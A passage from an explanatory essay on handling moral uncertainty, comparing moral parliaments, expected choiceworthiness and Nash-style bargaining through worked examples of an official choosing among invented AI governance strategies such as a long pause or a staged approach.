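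The delegates have to believe in the lottery because under ordinary majority voting, 51 of them could ignore the other 49. If every vote adds to an option's chance of winning, even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. But a real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects, so Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates never find out how the parliament really decides. They can do this because the delegates are imaginary; members of a real parliament would soon notice.

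### Why delegates compromise

Suppose two views, each with 50 delegates, score three options as follows:

| Option | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 100 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

If all the delegates vote for their favourites, A and B each have a 50% chance of winning, and each view has an expected score of 55. Both sides do better by voting for C, which gives them 60 each.

The compromise can win even if one view has more delegates. With 70 delegates for View 1 and 30 for View 2, sincere voting gives expected scores of 73 and 37. If delegates then switch to C in pairs, one from A and one from B, each pair raises both expected scores by 0.1. After 30 pairs have switched, C has 60 votes and A has 40, and the expected scores are 76 and 40. Under MEC, C would win only if View 1 had between about 44% and 56% of the total weight, counting both credence and stakes. Newberry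 and Ord make the same point with a diagram, and argue that MEC tends to select extreme options where a parliament would choose a compromise.

A moral parliament may also choose a compromise that MEC could never recommend. If C scored 50 on both views, either A or B would beat it under MEC whatever the exchange rate. Under proportional chances voting, the delegates would choose C only if they disliked risk, because an even lottery between A and B has an expected score of 55 for each side.

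High stakes give a view little extra power in this system. If the official multiplies every flourishing score by a thousand, the flourishing delegates still have 20 votes and still accept the same deals, because the multiplication doesn't change how they rank any two lotteries. Under MEC, any multiplier above 4 made Single project win. When a parliament considers several decisions together, delegates who think one decision is vital can gain support on it, but only by conceding something on another.

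A contributor to the LessWrong thread pointed out a drawback of this protection. With only two options and nothing to trade, the more probable theory wins even if far more is at stake under the other, so the parliament works like My Favourite Option. Another contributor suggested that the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise, so that they could agree to defer to whichever side has more at stake. A third proposed adding dummy bills that the delegates believe to be real, to give them something to trade, but conceded that this was ugly. For the official, the more practical remedy is to keep compromises such as Staged on the list.

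### A hundred delegates and four strategies

With the credences in the illustrative table, survival has 40 delegates and the other three criteria have 20 each. If all delegates vote sincerely, the survival and process delegates choose Long pause, the flourishing delegates choose Single project and the fairness delegates choose Staged. Long pause wins with 60 votes to 20 for each of the others.

The flourishing and process delegates can both do better than sincere voting if both groups switch to Staged. If the lottery were real, the switch would raise flourishing's expected score from 32 (0.2 × 100 for Single project plus 0.2 × 60 for Staged) to 36, and process's from 74 to 82. Staged would then lead Long pause by 60 votes to 40.

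This deal lowers the survival delegates' expected score from 83 to 73. They can offer the flourishing delegates a better deal, which is to return to the sincere votes but move 5 survival votes from Long pause to Single project. Flourishing's expected score then rises from 36 to 37, survival's rises from 73 to 81, and Long pause leads again with 55 votes.

The process delegates' expected score has now dropped to 69, so they have a reason to make their own offer. They could return to the first deal but let the flourishing delegates keep 3 votes on Single project. The table shows the expected scores at each stage.

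| Arrangement | Long pause | Single project | Staged | Survival | Flourishing | Fairness | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere votes | 60 | 20 | 20 | 83 | 32 | 56 | 74 |
| Flourishing and process switch to Staged | 40 | 0 | 60 | 73 | 36 | 84 | 82 |
| Survival gives 5 votes to Single project | 55 | 25 | 20 | 81 | 37 | 53 | 69 |
| Flourishing keeps 3 votes on Single project | 40 | 3 | 57 | 73 | 37.2 | 81 | 80 |

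The survival delegates could then offer a sixth vote, and if neither side gave up, the bidding could continue until Long pause and Single project were tied at 40 votes each, with flourishing at 52. The survival and process delegates would both have done better by voting sincerely, so they might agree to go back to sincere voting, and the flourishing delegates could start again. Under every arrangement in the table, some group of delegates could do better by making a new deal. Whether the official ends up with Long pause or Staged depends on who makes the last offer before the vote, and Newberry and Ord give no rule for who that is.

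The outcome also depends on whether delegates must keep their promises. The table shows the expected scores from the deal between the flourishing and process delegates if either group can break it when the vote comes. Each cell gives the score for flourishing first, then for process.

| | Process switches to Staged | Process stays with Long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing switches to Staged | 36, 82 | 24, 88 |
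| Flourishing stays with Single project | 44, 68 | 32, 74 |

Each group does better by voting for its favourite, whatever the other group does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each act in their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Without binding promises, the delegates vote sincerely and Long pause wins.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020) study this problem for real voters in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. When a randomly drawn ballot decides the winner, strategic voters tend to ignore compromises that would suit them better. Heitzig and Simmons propose letting each voter commit to supporting an option on the condition that few enough others refuse. The flourishing delegates could pledge to support Staged if fewer than 41% of the parliament refused to. The 40 survival delegates would refuse, so the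 pledge would lapse if even one process delegate also refused.

Heitzig and Simmons tested their method in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for her favourite, average satisfaction was about 61%, against 57% for a plain random ballot and 67% for plurality voting. Conditional commitments closed part of the gap between the random ballot and plurality voting, but most simulated voters still preferred the results of majority methods. The case for the lottery methods is that they don't let a majority shut out everyone else.

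The ban on blackmail is just as hard to apply. The survival delegates' offer of 5 votes looks like an ordinary trade. If they threatened to move all 40 of their votes to Single project unless the process delegates abandoned Staged, that would look like blackmail, because carrying out the threat would leave survival 16 points worse off and process 40 points worse off. But both moves use survival votes for Single project to influence someone else, and the 5-vote offer also hurts process. A rule would have to define what delegates may do to one another, which requires a baseline for what counts as making someone worse off.

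The pretence about the lottery can also lead delegates to make concessions that hurt them. The process delegates accept the first deal because, under the supposed lottery, it raises their expected score from 74 to 82. The parliament then adopts Staged, which they score at 70. If they had known the real voting rule, they would have refused the deal, and the parliament would have adopted Long pause, which they score at 100. One can defend the result on other grounds, since Staged scores at least 55 on every criterion and Long pause scores 0 on flourishing. But the official shouldn't say that all the delegates reached it by bargaining with a correct understanding of the rules.

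If she uses a parliament, she should therefore write down its rules before working out the result. She could allow binding deals, ban delegates from threatening to vote for an option they like less than their current choice, and give every group one chance to answer the last offer. Then she can change each rule in turn. In this example, Long pause wins without binding deals, and either Long pause or Staged can win with them.

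### Cycles, packages and constitutions

Like My Favourite Option, a parliament can go round in circles. Newberry and Ord show this with three views that each have a third of the delegates:

| Option | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

In a vote between A and B, A wins by two to one. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A, so the votes form a cycle. When only two options are available, the delegates cannot offer a compromise. The illustrative table happens to avoid such a cycle because Long pause beats every other strategy in a head-to-head vote, by 60 to 40 against Staged and by 80 to 20 against the other two.

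The official could put all the options to a single vote, which would stop the order of the votes from deciding the result, but a later vote on a shorter list could still reverse it. Newberry and Ord regard some defect of this kind as nearly unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism, and cite an earlier version of the result that every theory of risky choice is reckless, timid or non-transitive.

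Voting on issues separately can also produce a poor combination of policies. Suppose the parliament votes first on a treaty and later on how to share the benefits of AI. The survival delegates might concede the second vote to win the first, but they can't make that trade if the parliament treats each vote in isolation. It may then adopt a pair of policies that is worse, according to every view, than another pair it could have adopted. Deciding everything together would solve this. In the extreme case, a parliament would meet once and settle every choice a person will ever face, which Newberry and Ord recognize is far too complex to be practical. They recommend convening it for reasonably well-defined decisions with serious moral stakes. For the official, this probably means voting on whole AI strategies, including their treaties and sharing rules, and leaving out unrelated policy.

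The last objection Newberry and Ord consider is that political theorists disagree about the best constitution for a real parliament, so there is no agreed model to copy for an imaginary one. Every voting system has at least one serious theoretical defect, and most reward people for misrepresenting their preferences. Designing the ideal moral parliament may be about as hard as designing the ideal government. Newberry and Ord consider this a challenge but not a decisive objection, and they see some benefit in the variety of possible constitutions, because it lets them describe rival methods as parliaments too. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. My Favourite Option and MEC are parliaments without deals or tactical voting. My Favourite Option uses approval voting, where delegates vote for every option they find acceptable, and MEC uses range voting, where delegates score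 each option and the highest total wins.

This makes the methods easier to compare, but it also weakens the case for a parliament as a distinct method. Someone who says she follows her moral parliament has told us very little until she describes its rules. Newberry and Ord's stronger claim is that a parliament may be easier to use than MEC, because people can intuitively judge what delegates with different aims would accept. In Kira's choice of dinner, they expect her delegates to settle on the lentil curry. Few delegates like it best, but none strongly objects to it, whereas a majority strongly objects to the pork pie. That seems sensible, and they reach it without calculation. The official's example is harder because some delegates object to every strategy.

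### The Moral Parliament Tool

In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released its Moral Parliament Tool, a website where users can fill a parliament with delegates and see how it would divide a charitable budget. The delegates represent "worldviews", which include attitudes to risk as well as moral theories. Each worldview has weights from 0 to 1 for things that might matter, such as humans or fish, present or future individuals, pleasure or justice, and preventing harm or creating benefits. For each of 19 invented projects, the tool records how the benefits divide among these things and how large they would be if the project succeeded. The tool combines these figures with the weights to calculate how strongly each worldview supports each project.

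*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, presents a later version for health care that shows how the weights work. It assumes that 10% of the benefits of research on a new COVID-19 vaccine go to people now alive and 90% to future people. The Rule of Rescue worldview, which prioritizes people in immediate danger, gives present people a weight of 1 and future people 0, so on this dimension it counts only 10% of the benefits. The Social Engineer worldview gives present people 0.25 and future people 1, so it counts 92.5%. The benefits of antiviral drugs all go to people now alive, so Rule of Rescue counts 100% of them and Social Engineer counts 25%.

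The tool offers eight rules for turning the delegates' scores into a decision. Six of them can select a single policy, so the official can apply them to her own table:

| Rule | What it selects | Winner in the illustrative table |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The favourite of the largest group | Long pause |
| MEC | The highest credence-weighted average | Long pause |
| Borda | The most points for beating other options | Long pause |
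| Ranked choice | The majority winner, after eliminating the weakest options if necessary | Long pause |
| Maximin | The option whose lowest score is highest | Staged |
| Approval | The option that most delegates score above a threshold | Staged if the threshold is 50, Long pause if it is 58 |

The approval result depends on the threshold because the survival delegates score Staged at 55. With a threshold of 50, all 100 delegates approve of Staged and 80 approve of Long pause. With a threshold of 58, the 40 survival delegates no longer approve of Staged, which leaves it with 60 approvals, while Long pause still has 80.

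The other two rules divide a budget. In a "moral marketplace", each worldview spends a share proportional to its number of delegates. The tool's version of Nash bargaining starts from that division and lets the worldviews move to a different division that they prefer.

Clatterbuck and colleagues find that the rules give very different results when six equally represented worldviews divide a COVID-19 grant among five projects. MEC gives everything to vaccine research, because the two worldviews that favour it do so very strongly. The Borda rule selects a campaign to encourage vaccination, which every worldview ranks fairly high. Approval voting divides the money between those two projects, although only half the delegates approve of the result. Maximin spreads the grant almost evenly over all five. The marketplace funds everything except enforcing mask mandates, and My Favourite Theory gives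 no answer because no worldview has more delegates than the others.

The original tool shows the same pattern for a parliament modelled on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Rethink Priorities gave two-thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarians, based on a 2019 survey of the movement. My Favourite Theory strongly favours projects against global catastrophes. MEC divides the money between AI and shrimp welfare, ranked choice gives it all to shrimp welfare, and the marketplace and Nash bargaining spread it most widely. The money is spread partly because of an assumption that each extra dollar does less good than the last, but Rethink Priorities reports that the general pattern holds without it.

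Factual assumptions also affect the outcome. One of the invented projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. It does poorly in a parliament where all the worldviews have equal representation. If its assumed scale is ten times larger, it does well under MEC and Nash bargaining but still not under approval voting. Its rating doesn't change under a worldview that counts only benefits to people now alive, since the extra benefits go to future people.

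All these figures are illustrative, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that agreeing on them was hard. Its staff also doubt that the tool represents every moral view fairly. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the tool adds up a project's good and bad features, whereas some moral views prohibit certain actions absolutely. So the examples are good evidence that the choice of rule can determine the outcome, but poor evidence about which causes deserve money.

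### Parliaments for AI questions

*Navigating donation dilemmas* (Clatterbuck, October 2025) introduced a version that users can adapt to new problems by editing a spreadsheet. It came with ready-made parliaments for health care, global health charities, farmed animals and the growth of effective altruism. The last comes closest to AI strategy. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* describes its four worldviews, including AI Elites, the view that the movement should be small, highly committed and devoted mainly to AI safety. The delegates divide money among five invented projects, including AI safety videos and fellowships for people moving into the field. Rethink Priorities lacks reliable data on how well such projects work and does not endorse the results. None of the ready-made parliaments compares AI policies such as a pause and a single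 project.

AI safety researchers have mostly discussed moral parliaments as a way to guide the behaviour of AI systems rather than to choose a strategy. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research (2022)* proposes an automated parliament that an AI system would consult before acting. Combining several moral theories might make the system harder to game and less likely to overlook something important, and the system could ask people for help when it was unsure. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans (2023)* more cautiously describes a parliament with 40% utilitarian delegates, some of whom might want to replace humanity, while the Kantians would be firmly opposed. It warns that such a parliament would not guarantee a good outcome for people.

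An official could have language models play her delegates. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) ran two debates on a medical dilemma, each with six AI personas. The second debate replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist with a Kantian and a legal adviser, and the other four personas all ended with different positions than in the first. Two debates are very little evidence, but they point to a difference from Newberry and Ord's parliament, where delegates bargain over fixed aims. If the personas persuade one another, the outcome may depend on which personas take part as well as on the official's credences.

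### Dividing a budget and choosing one policy

The rules that give every worldview something work best when there is money to divide. Many philanthropists already split their giving among causes in proportion to their confidence in each, as Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. The official can divide what she controls in the same way, for instance by spending 40% of a research budget on preventing catastrophe and 20% on sharing the benefits of AI.

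She cannot divide the world's strategy into 60% Long pause, 20% Single project and 20% Staged. If only 60% of the leading developers halted, the others might overtake them, which would be worse for survival than a full halt and perhaps worse than Staged. The marketplace therefore does not directly answer her question. A parliament can still choose a compromise, but it has to be a single policy, such as Staged.

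## Bargaining between criteria

In the moral parliament, the delegates could keep outbidding one another, and the result depended on who made the last offer. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, replaces the bidding with a formula that identifies the final deal. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the best-known formula, which John Nash published in 1950, to the moral views that one person finds plausible. Each view has a representative, and the representatives agree on an option, or a lottery over options, without voting.

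### The Nash product

The official starts with the disagreement point, which is the set of scores the views fall back on if their representatives fail to agree. For every option, she works out how far each view's score rises above this fallback. She then raises each gain to the power of her credence in the view and multiplies the results:

N(A) = (W₁(A) − D₁)^C₁ × (W₂(A) − D₂)^C₂ × … × (Wₙ(A) − Dₙ)^Cₙ

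C is credence and W is choiceworthiness, as in the MEC formula, and D₁ is the first view's fallback score. The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the highest product. An option that scores below the fallback on any view does not qualify, because that view's representative would refuse it.

Because the method multiplies the views' gains, an option that gives one view no gain has a product of zero, however much the others gain. Each gain is raised to the power of that view's credence. With the credences in the illustrative table, doubling the gain on survival multiplies the product by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, while doubling the gain on fairness multiplies it by only 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Splitting a view into two identical halves doesn't change the product, because x^0.1 × x^0.1 = x^0.2. The method therefore avoids a problem with My Favourite Theory, whose choice can depend on how views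 are divided.

It also doesn't require the criteria to share a scale. If the official multiplies every flourishing score by a thousand, the fallback score grows by the same factor, so every product is multiplied by 1,000^0.2 (about four) and the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to a column also changes nothing, because the constant cancels when she subtracts the fallback score.

Nash derived his original, unweighted formula from four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list. Rescaling one party's scores must not change the result. The parties must not settle for a deal if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing a losing option must not change the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version because views with different credences should not have equal power.

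The formula tends to select compromises. If three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two views, with 0 as the fallback for both, it selects the middle option whenever the credence in each view is between 0.3 and 0.7.

### How the fallback decides the result

The same credences and scores can lead to very different strategies, depending on the fallback. The table lists five possibilities, with the scores in the order survival, flourishing, fairness and process.

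| Fallback | Scores | Best single strategy | Best result if lotteries are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion's worst score | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Staged | 76% Staged, 24% Long pause |
| The same, with Race off the list | 55, 0, 0, 0 | None | 66% Long pause, 31% Staged, 3% Single project |
| Race | 0, 30, 40, 30 | Staged | Staged |
| Single project | 60, 100, 0, 0 | Single project | Single project |
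| A draw among the criteria's favourites | 83, 32, 56, 74 | None | 60% Long pause, 20% Single project, 20% Staged |

If the fallback for each criterion is its worst score, Staged is the only single strategy with a positive product, because each of the others scores 0 on at least one criterion. Its product is 55^0.4 × 60^0.2 × 100^0.2 × 70^0.2, or about 66.2. A lottery that gives Long pause a 24% chance has a slightly higher product, 67.3.

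This is a weaker recommendation for Staged than it seems. With this fallback, a strategy that comes last on any criterion gets a product of zero, even if it is last by one point. Staged avoids last place on survival only because Race is on the list, and Race is worse than Staged on all four criteria. If the official removes Race, the worst survival score rises from 0 to 55. Staged then gains nothing on survival, no single strategy has a positive product, and the best lottery favours Long pause over Staged by about two to one.

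Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this problem with the example of a grant-maker choosing between cash transfers to poor people, vegan leaflets and the eradication of a disease. A fourth proposal is to study migraine by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. It should not affect the choice among the other three, but it can if its terrible score for animals is included in the fallback. They suggest ignoring any option if another is better on one view and at least as good on all the others. Under this rule, the official gets the lottery that mostly favours Long pause, whether or not Race is on the list.

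With Race as the fallback, Long pause drops out because it scores 0 on flourishing, against Race's 30. Single project drops out because it scores below Race on both fairness and process. Staged improves on Race by 55, 30, 60 and 40 points on the four criteria, and no lottery over the strategies gives a higher product of gains. Long pause would need a flourishing score above about 46 to overtake Staged.

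If Single project is the fallback, the flourishing representative already has the best available score and would refuse any alternative, so Single project remains the outcome. The same is true of Long pause and Staged, because each scores highest on at least one criterion. Of the four strategies, only Race could be replaced through bargaining if it were the fallback.

The last row uses another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's suggestions, a lottery in which each view's top-ranked strategy is chosen with probability equal to the credence in that view. No other lottery over the four strategies is at least as good on every criterion, so there is no alternative that all the representatives would accept, and the result is the original lottery.

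*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) plays down the difficulty, arguing that scoring what happens without an agreement is much like scoring any other action. The official can indeed score each of these fallbacks easily, but the scores don't tell her which one to use.

### What happens to AI without an agreement

Moral views do not literally negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations failed. They would choose whichever fallback makes the method give satisfactory answers in general. An official who chose a fallback this way for a single decision could easily settle on the one that led to the strategy she already wanted.

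AI policy offers a firmer basis, because companies continue to develop AI while governments deliberate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses this assumption in a model of two rival blocs that race if they reach no agreement, with a significant risk of a catastrophe that severely harms both. If the official's indecision would also lead to a race, Race is the natural fallback and Staged is the bargaining solution.

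But a race can also end with a single winner. Suppose the official thinks that failing to agree would lead to Single project with probability r, and otherwise to Race as described in the table. Flourishing's fallback score is then 30 + 70r, which exceeds its score of 60 for Staged when r is above 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, no single strategy is acceptable to every representative. Someone with a strong flourishing view may therefore have little reason to compromise if she expects the race to produce the permanent settlement she favours.

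Failing to agree might also lead to a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. It allows that winning may do more harm than good, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium. If the official expected this, Long pause would be closer to the true fallback, and the survival and process representatives would have little reason to give it up.

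The fallback can also change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing, so that a country developing AI in secret could reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave others less time to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. All three are far shorter than Long pause's ten years, so the official should include the risk of collapse when she scores Long pause itself. She should also rescore the fallback if she returns to the decision in two years, because a race that starts with more computing power may be more dangerous than one that starts now.

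### Deciding on a pause and permanent institutions together

The method can also give different answers depending on whether the official makes her decisions together or separately. Suppose she gives survival and flourishing a credence of 0.5 each, and has to decide whether to pause AI development and whether to make the institutions that govern it permanent. A pause scores 9 on survival and −1 on flourishing. Permanent institutions score 1 on survival and −9 on flourishing. Rejecting either measure reverses the signs of its scores. These figures are also invented.

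| Combination | Survival | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, permanent institutions | 10 | −10 |
| Pause, no permanent institutions | 8 | 8 |
| No pause, permanent institutions | −8 | −8 |
| No pause, no permanent institutions | −10 | 10 |

Suppose she considers the pause by itself, with each view's worst score as the fallback. If she pauses with probability x, survival gains 18x and flourishing gains 2(1 − x). The product is the square root of 36x(1 − x), which is highest when x is one half, so she should toss a coin. Survival has nine times as much at stake on this question as on the other, but this affects only the constant 36, not the best value of x. The same reasoning leads to a coin toss over permanence, and each view's expected total is 0.

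If she decides both questions together, pausing without permanent institutions scores 8 under each view, 18 points above the fallback of −10. No other combination or lottery has a higher product. Each view's preferred option is chosen on the question that matters more under that view, as when delegates trade votes. This remains the best combination as long as her credence in each view is between 0.1 and 0.9.

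Greaves and Cotton-Barratt introduced the problem with the example of Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing the risk of extinction. They consider it a serious objection to bargaining that the result depends on whether her choices are treated as one decision or two. A single plan for her whole life would avoid the problem, but nobody can make one, and any smaller grouping of choices seems arbitrary. MEC does not have this problem if the questions are separate on every view, because the total for a combination of options is the sum of the totals for each option. With the scores above on a common scale, pausing without permanent institutions is best under MEC whether the questions are decided together or separately.

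Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both her questions at once, so she should treat them as one choice. This also works for an official negotiating a treaty that covers both the pause and the institutions. It works less well if her ministry controls the pause and a conference next year will settle the institutions, since she would then have to go back to a coin toss merely because of how governments divide their work.

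In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd lets the representatives make contracts about later choices. In his example, two equally credible views divide 100 units of a resource now and another 100 later. The use each view cares about most is available at only one of those times, and the times differ. If each view spends half the resource each time, both score 750. If each instead controls all 100 units at the time that matters most to it, both score 1,100. When the person's credences or evidence change, Lloyd recalculates the contracts as if she had always had the new ones, so an old deal does not bind her to a view she has largely abandoned. An official could likewise plan the pause with next year's conference in mind, even though she cannot yet decide what the conference will do.

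### Compromises and coin tosses

Maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so an extra point counts for more on a view where the gain is small. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the result aversion to moral risk. They compare two acts under two equally credible views on a common scale, with fallback scores of 0. The first act is equally likely to score 2 on the first view and 1 on the second, or the reverse, so its expected score is 1.5 on each view. The second act always scores 2 on the first view and 1 on the second. MEC ranks the acts equally, but the first has the higher Nash product, at 1.5 against about 1.41.

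The Nash solution is not cautious about uncertainty over the facts. A strategy that is certain to score 60 on every criterion has the same product as one with an even chance of scoring 120 or 0 on all of them. MEC also treats these two strategies alike, but avoiding disaster is part of the usual appeal of a compromise. An official who chose the Nash solution because it seemed safe could end up supporting a gamble that could end in catastrophe by every one of her criteria.

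For the same reason, a compromise and a suitably weighted lottery are equally good under this method. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who is unsure whether to spend a charitable budget on poverty or animal welfare. If each view's score rises in proportion to the money spent on its cause, and each view's worst score is the fallback, the best split matches his credences. Giving the whole budget to one cause, chosen by a coin weighted by those credences, is just as good. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy to toss the coin. One could defend the coin toss on the grounds that donations overall would still be split if thousands of donors did the same, but this argument doesn't apply to a global AI strategy, which would be chosen by a single toss.

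The method can prefer a lottery to every option in it. In the separate decision about a pause, pausing and not pausing each have a product of 0, while a coin toss between them has a product of 3. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that this is irrational, because a decision-maker should randomize between outcomes only if she is indifferent between them and the lottery. It makes the same objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the best-known alternative to Nash's.

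### When a view with little credence still wins

Because multiplying a view's scores has no effect, a view cannot take over the decision merely by claiming enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a form of fanaticism is still possible. Suppose a view with high credence favours option A and a view with low credence favours option B. If these are the only options, the Nash solution is B whenever

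C₂/C₁ > [(W₁(A) − W₁(B)) / (W₁(B) − D₁)] × [(W₂(B) − D₂) / (W₂(B) − W₂(A))]

The first fraction is small if, on the high-credence view, the fallback is far worse than either option. The second is close to 1 if, on the low-credence view, the fallback is hardly worse than A. When both are true, the representative of the high-credence view has a much stronger reason than the other representative to concede rather than let the talks fail.

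AI could fit this description. Suppose the official is 99% confident in a view on which human extinction would be a catastrophe, and gives the remaining 1% to a view on which it would matter little if AI systems replaced people. Option A scores 100 on the first view and 0 on the second, while option B scores 0 on the first and 100 on the second. Suppose also that failing to agree leads to a race that scores −20,000 on the first view and −1 on the second. The right-hand side is then (100/20,000) × (101/100), or about 0.005. The left-hand side is 1/99, or about 0.01, which is larger, so B wins.

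This bargaining weakness can also affect survival in the illustrative table. With Race as the fallback, Long pause's higher survival score multiplies its product relative to Staged's by (100/55)^0.4, or about 1.27. If Race scored −900 on survival instead of 0, the factor would be only (1,000/955)^0.4, or about 1.02. The worse a race would be for survival, the less survival would influence the choice between the other options. That seems backwards for an official whose main reason to act is the danger of the race.

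Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not assume that fanaticism is always a mistake. They describe someone who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but devotes her life to them because about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. They say her choice seems wrong, but they do not treat that impression as decisive.

Overall, they tentatively prefer at least one version of MEC. They find that normalized versions of MEC ignore options nobody should choose about as well as bargaining does, and handle compromises and combined decisions better. Bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better, which they consider the most plausible reason to disagree with them. The 2024 journal version is more favourable to bargaining. In the wording Kaczmarek and colleagues quote from it, bargaining is neither "obviously superior" nor "clearly inferior" to MEC.

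### Giving each view a share of the resources

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a different kind of bargaining, in which each view gets a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. Each view's representative may spend its share or make deals with the others. The fallback is the outcome if each representative spent its own share, so she does not need to imagine how the talks might break down.

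The main example is Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a view that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Neither view's representative has anything to offer the other, so Jane divides the money in proportion to her credences. Under MEC, she would usually give everything to one cause. If she has 60% credence in the first view, and each view considers its own cause five times as good per dollar as the other, expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, where d is the percentage spent on deworming, so it is highest when all the money goes to deworming.

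The case for MEC relied on treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, and Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt the comparison. They think a morally uncertain person should look for the best compromise rather than the best gamble. Lloyd adds that someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect her luck to even out, whereas a moral view that is wrong about one choice will be wrong about every choice of the same kind. Lloyd's point removes one common argument for averaging, though it does not refute MEC, which also applies to single gambles.

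Dividing the resources works badly when one view's favourite is harmful according to another. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a person who is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them. If she funds a fertility programme and a contraception programme equally, they cancel out. The representatives can do better by agreeing to fund bed nets against malaria, which both views consider worthwhile. If f, c and m are the shares spent on fertility, contraception and malaria, the two views score her spending as

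10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

The even split scores 0 on both, while the Nash solution, spending everything on malaria, scores 3 on both. An official could waste money in the same way by funding campaigns for and against a pause in proportion to her credences. If both sides would welcome better tests for dangerous AI capabilities, she should fund those instead.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, notes that the representatives will not always reach such a deal. If one has £1,000 and the other has £1, the richer one may prefer to fund its favourite option, even though the other will cancel out a tiny part of the effect. He thinks bargaining also limits the influence of fanatical views, because a view with a tiny credence gets only a tiny share of the money. With this approach, someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of charity would give away roughly 10% of her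 money, whereas MEC would lead her to give away nearly all she could spare.

Lloyd argues that proportional shares require a new fallback as well as a new starting point. Suppose a person has 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the health view is risk-averse and the fallback is a lottery between the two views' preferred options, its representative will accept about half the budget to avoid the chance of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a view's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

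He also replaces Nash's formula, which applies only to views that rank gambles by their expected scores. This limitation, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit is awkward, excludes some versions of views that forbid certain acts outright. Lloyd's procedure can accommodate these views because it needs only rankings. Each representative first names its favourite acceptable outcome, then gradually adds lower-ranked ones until some outcome is on everyone's list.

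Neither approach gives a view more power when more is at stake under it. If the official moved her credence from one view to an otherwise identical view with stakes a hundred times higher, her share-out would not change. Lloyd accepts this because he denies that anyone can compare stakes between views. Even for the two kinds of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count, he thinks one could say that people matter more under the humans-only version, since nothing else matters under it. For someone who finds at least some comparisons convincing, as MacAskill and colleagues do, the method leaves out information she has.

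### A pause cannot be shared out

Kaczmarek and colleagues adapt their method for indivisible choices, such as a global pause. Their example is a flooded mine with 10 giraffes trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. The person choosing is evenly divided between Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

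| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead hold a lottery in which each representative's chance of winning equals the credence in their view, and the winner chooses the action. Before the draw, the representatives can agree on what the winner will do. Without a deal, the expected value is 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft raises these to 16 and 8, so the representatives agree that whoever wins will block neither.

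Sometimes no such deal is possible. If a person has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that she must not, the lottery gives her a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer a second version. In it, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, only the representatives believe in the lottery, and the person takes the action with the highest chance of winning, which here means not pushing the man.

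For the official, the tickets produce the draw in the last row of the fallback table, and no deal improves on it for all four criteria. The first version would leave the world's AI strategy to chance, with a 20% probability of Single project. The second selects Long pause, which has a 60% chance in the draw. But when the representatives cannot agree, the second version is the same as My Favourite Option, which ignores the stakes. Using Lloyd's procedure instead of Nash's formula would not help, because only one outcome is acceptable to everyone. If two representatives could make a deal without the others' consent, those for flourishing and process could again agree on Staged, and the bidding from the parliament would resume.

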